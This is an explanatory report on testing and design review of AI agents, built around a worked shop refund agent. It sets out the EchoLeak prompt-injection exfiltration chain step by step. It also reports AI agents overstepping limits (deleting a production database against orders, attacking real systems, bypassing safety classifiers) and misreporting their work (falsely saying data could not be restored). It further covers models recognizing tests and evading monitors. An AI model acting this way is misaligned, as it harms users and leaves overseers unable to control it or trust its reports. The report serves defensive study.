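| Failed attacks in the test | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 real attempts at that rate |
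|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

An agent can pass a test of 300 emails without a single failure and still have a failure rate high enough that it would probably fail within 100 attacks. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the test can't show that it is.

The same calculation works for a perfect record of successes. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network 12 times out of 12, so its true success rate on that network is probably at least 0.05^(1/12), or 78%.

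Testers break the independence assumption more often than any other. If they produce 300 emails by rewording 10 ideas, they have something closer to 10 tests than to 300, and the upper bound for 10 tests is about 26%. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Counting each scenario once gives an upper bound of about 2.3%. Many attempts in each scenario would strengthen the evidence for those scenarios but wouldn't add new ones.

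The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. The 300 failed attacks are almost no evidence of whether a new kind of attack would succeed. Spotlighting looked safe against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and testing it against more of the same attacks would not have exposed its weakness to adaptive ones.

### Faults that appear only in a running agent

The redesigned refund agent lets the shop avoid some of this uncertainty. For a customer who has bought three items, a hijacked reading model has only 36 ways to fill in the form. Testers can skip the model and submit all 36 forms to the code that handles them. They should repeat this for customers with earlier refunds, expensive orders and unknown addresses. If the code refuses every improper refund, the result holds for the tested cases however clever the attacker's email is.

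Tests like this check whether the developers built what the reviewers approved. The table gives examples of faults that would not appear in the plan.

| Fault | Example | Test that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation error | Two requests for the same refund arrive together, and both pass before the controller records either | Send simultaneous requests |
| Wrong setting | A developer opened the address allow-list during a trial and forgot to restore it | Try to email an outside address |
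| Unexpected model behavior | The reading model marks items as broken when customers are merely angry about a delay | Run old emails for which staff know the right answer |
| Control that doesn't work | The alert on repeated refunds goes to a mailbox nobody reads | Trigger the alert and time the response |

Real tests find similar faults. During external testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and no attacker was directing it.

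Such behavior occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test of 3,000 runs would have a 26% chance of catching it at least once. The refund agent handles about 110,000 cases a year, so the same rate would produce about 11 incidents a year. Monitoring can find problems too rare to show up in a test of reasonable size, but by then a real customer may have been affected.

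Tests can be faulty. CAISI had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's attack scenarios before using them. In a separate review of cybersecurity tests, CAISI read the records of what agents had done and found that GPT-5 had sometimes solved a challenge by looking up a published solution online, so the score alone would have overstated the model's skill. The shop's testers should also read a sample of records, including those of failed attacks, since an attack may have failed only because the test database was offline.

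### Models that recognize a test

A test predicts an agent's behavior in real use only if the agent behaves the same way during the test. Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that agents may change their behavior during an evaluation, or when they mistake an ordinary task for one.

Recent models seem to recognize tests more often. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 shares the heightened suspicion already noted in Mythos 5.2. thezvi quotes a similar OpenAI finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. He suspects that the newer model recognized that it was being evaluated and did worse on some biology tests as a result, deliberately or not, but the mixed results he cites could have other explanations.

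If a model can recognize tests, its measured attack success rate could be too low. Suppose it recognizes 80% of tests and resists every injection in them, but follows 5% of injections in the remaining tests and in real use. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2 × 5%, or 1%, while real attackers would succeed 5% of the time. More tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the 1% figure without correcting it.

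Testers can also overestimate the danger, because a model that treats the scenario as unreal may take risks it would otherwise avoid. They can't correct for either effect without knowing how often the model recognizes a test and how that changes its behavior.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can understate how often it recognizes a test, because it may do so without saying so. Reading its written reasoning may not be enough to catch these cases. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what appears in that reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. For its 5.2 models, Anthropic also uses outside testers and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, has urged NIST to support better methods for dealing with models that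 recognize tests.

Recognizing a test matters less for rule-enforced controls. With the same settings, the transaction controller compares a refund with the order price in the same way whether or not the order is part of a test. The shop can therefore trust a clean test of the controller more than a clean test of the reading model.

To check the reading model, the shop could have testers buy ordinary items and send their hostile emails to the live inbox, among real complaints. Staff would need a way to reverse any refund that got through. If the model fails more often in the live inbox than in the test environment, the shop should rely on the live result and look for the cause. The model may have detected that it was being tested, or someone may have forgotten to copy a setting.

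## Design-stage review compared with later testing

The shop has limited time for design reviews and later-stage tests, and the argument for spending most of it on design has three premises:

1. Flaws are cheaper to fix early.
2. The most damaging flaws in agents lie in their access and data flows, which reviewers can see in a plan.
3. Testing can't prove that such flaws are absent.

### Whether early fixes are cheaper

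Software engineers often hear that an error costs 1 unit to fix during design, 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. At those rates, a $100 change to the refund agent's design would cost $6,000 to $10,000 after launch. Companies that sell security products repeat similar figures. Synopsys, for example, cites IBM's Systems Sciences Institute for a sixfold increase.

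In a note titled *Rubric*, Laurent Bossavit traced the ratios to their source. They became widely known through a textbook by Roger Pressman, who cited 1981 course notes from that IBM institute. The institute was an internal training program and did not do research. Any project data behind the ratios would date from 1981 at the latest and could be as old as 1967. In July 2021, Hillel Wayne concluded in his newsletter Computer Things that the chart is completely made up, as far as anybody knows. Bossavit's evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that nobody can find the data.

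Other figures have changed in the retelling. *Diseased disciplines* describes a chart that was quoted with its meaning reversed. The original claim was that early errors cost more the later they are found. In the misquoted version, errors found in live software cost more the earlier they were introduced.

A better source is Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which used data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) that nearly every citation they followed led back to this book or to Boehm's related work. Boehm's curve for the cost of fixing an error rises about 100-fold before delivery on large projects and is flatter on small ones. He first reported this increase in 1976, when programmers still used punch cards.

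Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers logged their working time in minutes. The table shows the median time to fix an error.

| Error introduced during | Found in the first review | Found in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

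Of the increases in the study, only the one for planning errors was statistically significant. These errors took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing (tests of single pieces of code), a threefold increase, which is far less than a hundredfold one.

The study is good evidence against a universal multiplier, but it doesn't show that delay adds no work. Menzies and colleagues tested for a dramatic increase, defined as a late fix taking longer than the fixes in all earlier phases combined. They also divided the time for each work session equally among the errors it removed, which hides a single slow fix among quick ones. They did not consider how severe the errors were. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method developed by the employer of two of the researchers. The median project lasted only two months, and the data end before delivery.

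Evidence from elsewhere on whether late fixes cost more is mixed. Menzies and colleagues cite workshop reports that fixes on large projects cost 137 times as much after delivery as early on at Toshiba, and 117 times as much at IBM, though nobody can check the raw data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, fixing certain non-critical errors took 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Wayne tentatively suggests that the type of error matters more than the delay. In one analysis he cites, the bugs that took six days or more to fix included unexpected interactions between features, which are easier to catch in requirements than in code.

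The shop therefore shouldn't use the old multipliers in its budget for the agent. The address allow-list takes the same few lines of code before or after launch. Delay has two other drawbacks that do apply to agents.

One is the harm a live agent does before anyone fixes it, which Menzies and colleagues did not measure. A review is worth its price if

chance that it prevents a loss × size of the loss > cost of the review

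Suppose two people spend a day on the review at $100 an hour each, which costs $1,600. If the only possible loss is one hijacked case at $6,000, the review needs a 27% chance of preventing it to break even. If an attacker could repeat the attack ten times before anyone noticed, a 2.7% chance is enough. The shop can make this estimate without knowing how long a fix takes at either stage.

The other is the cost of changing a decision that much else depends on. Menzies and colleagues accept that delaying changes to basic architecture may still be expensive. They contrast the design of an aircraft carrier with the software for its radar displays. For the refund agent, the basic decision is whether the model or the shop's code chooses the next step. Reversing it after launch would mean rebuilding the agent and retraining the staff who work with it.

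### Whether the worst flaws are visible in a plan

A data flow diagram should show all three parts of the lethal trifecta, the combination that lets an attacker steal data through an agent. This combination is common. Willison's blog has 45 posts about attacks that use planted text to send private data out of chatbots.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company limits the damage from injections that get past its defenses. For example, Microsoft restricts which files an assistant may read and has the user send any email the assistant drafts.

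One good objection is that a diagram contains only the flows known to the people who drew it, and the student reviewers described earlier missed almost two-thirds of the threats they should have found. Another is that published incidents are a biased sample. Security researchers look for data leaks and write about them, but few people would publish an account of an agent that chose the wrong lamp for months. Nobody has measured what share of the harm from agents comes from flaws in access.

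Limiting an agent's access can protect against attacks that no reviewer imagined. If the refund agent can't read other customers' orders, it can't leak them, whatever the attack. Flaws in access and data flow therefore determine how large the worst loss can be, even if other flaws cause more of the everyday losses. This makes a design-stage review most valuable for an agent whose worst loss would be severe.

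### What testing and review can prove

As the calculation for 300 failed attacks showed, a test with no successful attacks only puts an upper bound on the success rate, and only for similar attacks. A design choice can produce what Microsoft calls a deterministic defense, which guarantees that a particular attack fails even when the model behaves unpredictably. Testing a weaker defense can't provide that guarantee, which is the strongest argument for working on the design.

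However, reviewers can only prove things about the planned system. Developers may build a different one, or the rule may have a gap. Testers can sometimes prove more, for example by trying all 36 ways to fill in the refund form.

There are only 36 cases because the designers left out a free-text field. Good design can reduce an open-ended question about a model to a list of cases short enough to test in full. This supports reviewing the design before testing, but it doesn't show that the review should get more hours than testing.

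### What a plan cannot show about the model

The main argument against relying on design-stage review is that nobody can tell from a plan how a model will behave. Anthropic published strong evidence for this in September 2026. It ran eight of its models through the same simulated capture-the-flag exercise, a security contest in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden text. The exercise could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or planting a malicious file.

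| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |

A reviewer with the plan for this exercise could not have predicted that the models' rates of bad behavior would range from 12% to 82%. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behavior. The differences between models are harder to dismiss, although Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact ranking.

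A model's behavior matters less for actions that the system around it can block. A sealed network protects outsiders equally well from a model that tries to attack them 82% of the time and one that tries 12% of the time. But the model's judgment is the only control on harmful actions the system allows, such as a refund for the wrong lamp.

Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how these arguments apply in practice. Almost any failure looks preventable afterwards, so it is only fair to judge each incident by what a reviewer or tester could have known at the time.

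### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this data by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack worked:

1. The attacker wrote the email as if its instructions were for the employee and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's injection detector let it through.
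2. The email repeated the instructions under many headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.
3. When the employee asked such a question, Copilot read the email along with internal material. The email told it to put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address.
4. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognized only the usual way of writing them. The attacker used another standard form, in which the address appears on a separate line.
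5. The attacker made the link an image, so the employee's browser would fetch it without a click.
6. The browser accepted images only from approved sites. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any other address on request, so it passed the data to the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, announced it on June 11, and reported that it had affected no customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first known case of weaponizing prompt injection to steal data from a production system. That wording is too strong, because only researchers are known to have exploited the flaw.

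A design review could have caught the combination of a prompt that mixed outsiders' email with internal files and an answer window that loaded images automatically. But the data left through the display of the answer, and a reviewer who looked only at Copilot's tools might have missed that route because, as Reddy and Gujral point out, Copilot could not send email on its own.

A reviewer would have been less likely to find the unusual link format or the Teams address. Testers are better placed to find such flaws, since they could have tried every standard way of writing a link and checked whether any of the roughly 30 entries on the list of approved sites would forward a request. Aim Security's work was a successful test of this kind, but it took place after the product was in use.

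The link filter and the list of approved sites were rule-enforced controls, but they failed because the filter didn't cover every kind of link and the list included a site that would fetch anything. Someone therefore has to test whether such rules cover everything they should.

Microsoft had plenty of warning about the general problem. In 2023 it fixed a flaw in Bing Chat, Copilot's predecessor, that leaked data automatically through images. In early 2024 a researcher showed the company that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search for other emails and hide their contents in a link, though the user had to click the link. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes the attack and the researcher's advice that Microsoft should ideally stop displaying links at all. Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A reviewer in 2024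 could therefore reasonably have asked for a design that displayed no outside links or images, even without knowing about the Teams address.

Copilot would have been high risk under the TrustX rule, because it could read some organizations' most valuable data. It might have been low risk under a scheme based only on its actions, since it mostly read and summarized. Customers' reviews could have done little about the flaw, and Ravia believes that no administrator's setting would have prevented it. However, Microsoft lets customers restrict which files Copilot may use, which would have limited what an attacker could take.

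### The deletion of a production database by Replit's agent

The second incident involved no attacker. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit, and he described the experience in public posts. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a command that deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

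Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that this was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, and was working on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

A design review should have caught this flaw. A software development agent had permission to delete live data, and only a written instruction, which is a model-based control, protected that data during the freeze. A reviewer could have objected without any experience with AI agents, because developers had kept test and production systems apart for decades and the principle of least privilege dates from 1975.

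Testing would have been a less reliable way than design review to find that the agent could delete data during a freeze. Suppose the agent did this in one session out of 1,000. A test of 500 sessions would have a 39% chance of including at least one deletion, yet 100,000 real sessions would produce about 100. Testing would have been better at correcting the agent's false statement that the data could not be recovered. A single practice restoration would have shown that it could, and support staff could have told users.

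The agent would probably have been high risk under the TrustX rule because it could run destructive commands on live data. It would have warranted a lower level if it had access only to a disposable copy of the database. This incident is the best support for putting design first, since one change to the agent's permissions would have made its disobedience almost harmless.

### Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests

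The third case is harder because the plan was sound on the most important point. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests run on systems built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

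Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and a fourth in September:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, where it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database.
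- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The plan called for a sealed network, so a design review could have found that everything depended on that seal, but it could not have found the open connection. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense. The prompts did not list permitted targets, and neither company had a reliable procedure for confirming that the network was closed. Reviewers who required an owner for every control would have had to ask which company was responsible for checking the connection.

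Testing the environment would have found the fault quickly. Before each exercise, a program could have tried to reach an outside address and canceled the exercise if the connection succeeded. Anthropic now requires partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under supervision and to confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the environment.

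Anthropic's testing of the models was less successful. The company had seen milder forms of the same behavior, but its pre-release tests did not show that a model might behave this badly. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed evidence about whether it was a simulation. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. Even so, it believes none of the incidents would have occurred in a properly isolated environment.

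Reading records afterwards was also an unreliable safeguard. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had attacked real systems. Staff reading a random 5% of the records would have had only a 26% chance of seeing any of the six. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

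Before the incidents, a careful reviewer could have known that network settings fail and that containing a capable attacker should not depend on a single setting. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues similarly in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that cybersecurity basics from the past three decades still decide the outcome. But no one could reasonably have expected a reviewer to predict that a model would hunt for a phone number, register an email account and publish malware to win a game.

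The risk level depends on whether the assessor trusts that the network is sealed. Anthropic acknowledges that a test range with only fictional contents "may appear to be low-risk". Under the TrustX rule it would have been high risk, because the models worked for 10 to 34 hours without real-time oversight, which scores 3 for autonomy. The rule would have given the right warning here, although it seemed too strict for an agent that sorts news articles. Scoring the tests once with the network sealed and once with it open would have given the same warning and also shown the reason for it.

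### How the two methods compare

A design-stage review would have been enough to prevent the Replit deletion. It could also have prevented EchoLeak if Microsoft had accepted a product that displayed no external links or images. Testing the network would have been the simplest protection against Anthropic's incidents. These cases show where each method tends to succeed and fail, but three well-known cases can't establish how often each one works.

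| | Design-stage review | Later-stage testing |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Excess access, missing limits, paths from untrusted text to private data | Coding errors, wrong settings, gaps in rules, bad model behavior |
| Certainty | Can rule out a whole class of attack, if developers build the system as planned | Can prove that a flaw exists, but can prove its absence only if testers try every case |
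| Cost | Mostly staff time, with little extra cost for guarding against rarer failures | Staff time and computing, with a cost that rises steeply for rare failures |
| Timing | Before building, and before any change to tools, data or connections | Before release, after every change, and during operation |
| Typical failure | Reviewers overlook a path, or assume that a control works | Testers try the wrong attacks, or the model behaves differently in a test |

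Testing takes more work as the acceptable risk gets smaller, because testers need ten times as many failed attacks to lower the upper bound on the success rate tenfold. Design-stage reviewers check the same eleven flows in the refund agent's diagram however small a risk the shop is willing to accept.

### Dividing the effort by risk level

Khoo and colleagues want riskier systems to receive more scrutiny than low-risk ones. That principle determines how much total effort an agent deserves, but not how to divide that effort between design-stage review and later testing. No study has measured the best division, so the figures below are rough judgments for an agent about as complicated as the shop's.

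| Risk level | Design-stage review | Later-stage testing | Share for design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 hours to confirm the tools, the data and the facts behind the rating | 1 hour to check the settings and try a few hostile inputs | About two-thirds |
| Medium | 3 days for data flows, attack paths and permissions | 3 days to attack every limit and the model | About half |
| High | 2 weeks, including a second group of reviewers and a plan for the failure of each main control | 3 weeks before release, then live monitoring and repeated tests | Two-fifths before release, and less over time |

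For a low-risk agent, the main danger is that the rating is wrong or out of date, which a reviewer can usually discover from the list of tools and data. A high-risk agent needs much more design review and testing. Testing takes the larger share because rare failures matter more and every new model requires new tests. The claim that most effort should go into design therefore holds for simple agents but not for the most dangerous ones.

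The design review should come first at every risk level because it can make some tests unnecessary. If the shop removes the agent's ability to email arbitrary addresses, testers no longer have to measure how often a hostile email could make the model do so. They only have to confirm that the mail tool blocks messages to unapproved addresses.

The restricted refund agent is medium risk, so the shop might set aside six days. Reviewers would spend three days on the data flows, attack paths and permission table, then turn each row of the table into a test. These tests might take a day, leaving two days for attacks on the model that reads the email. The tests of the rules can run automatically before every release, so that if a support worker opens the allow-list, it doesn't stay open until the next review.
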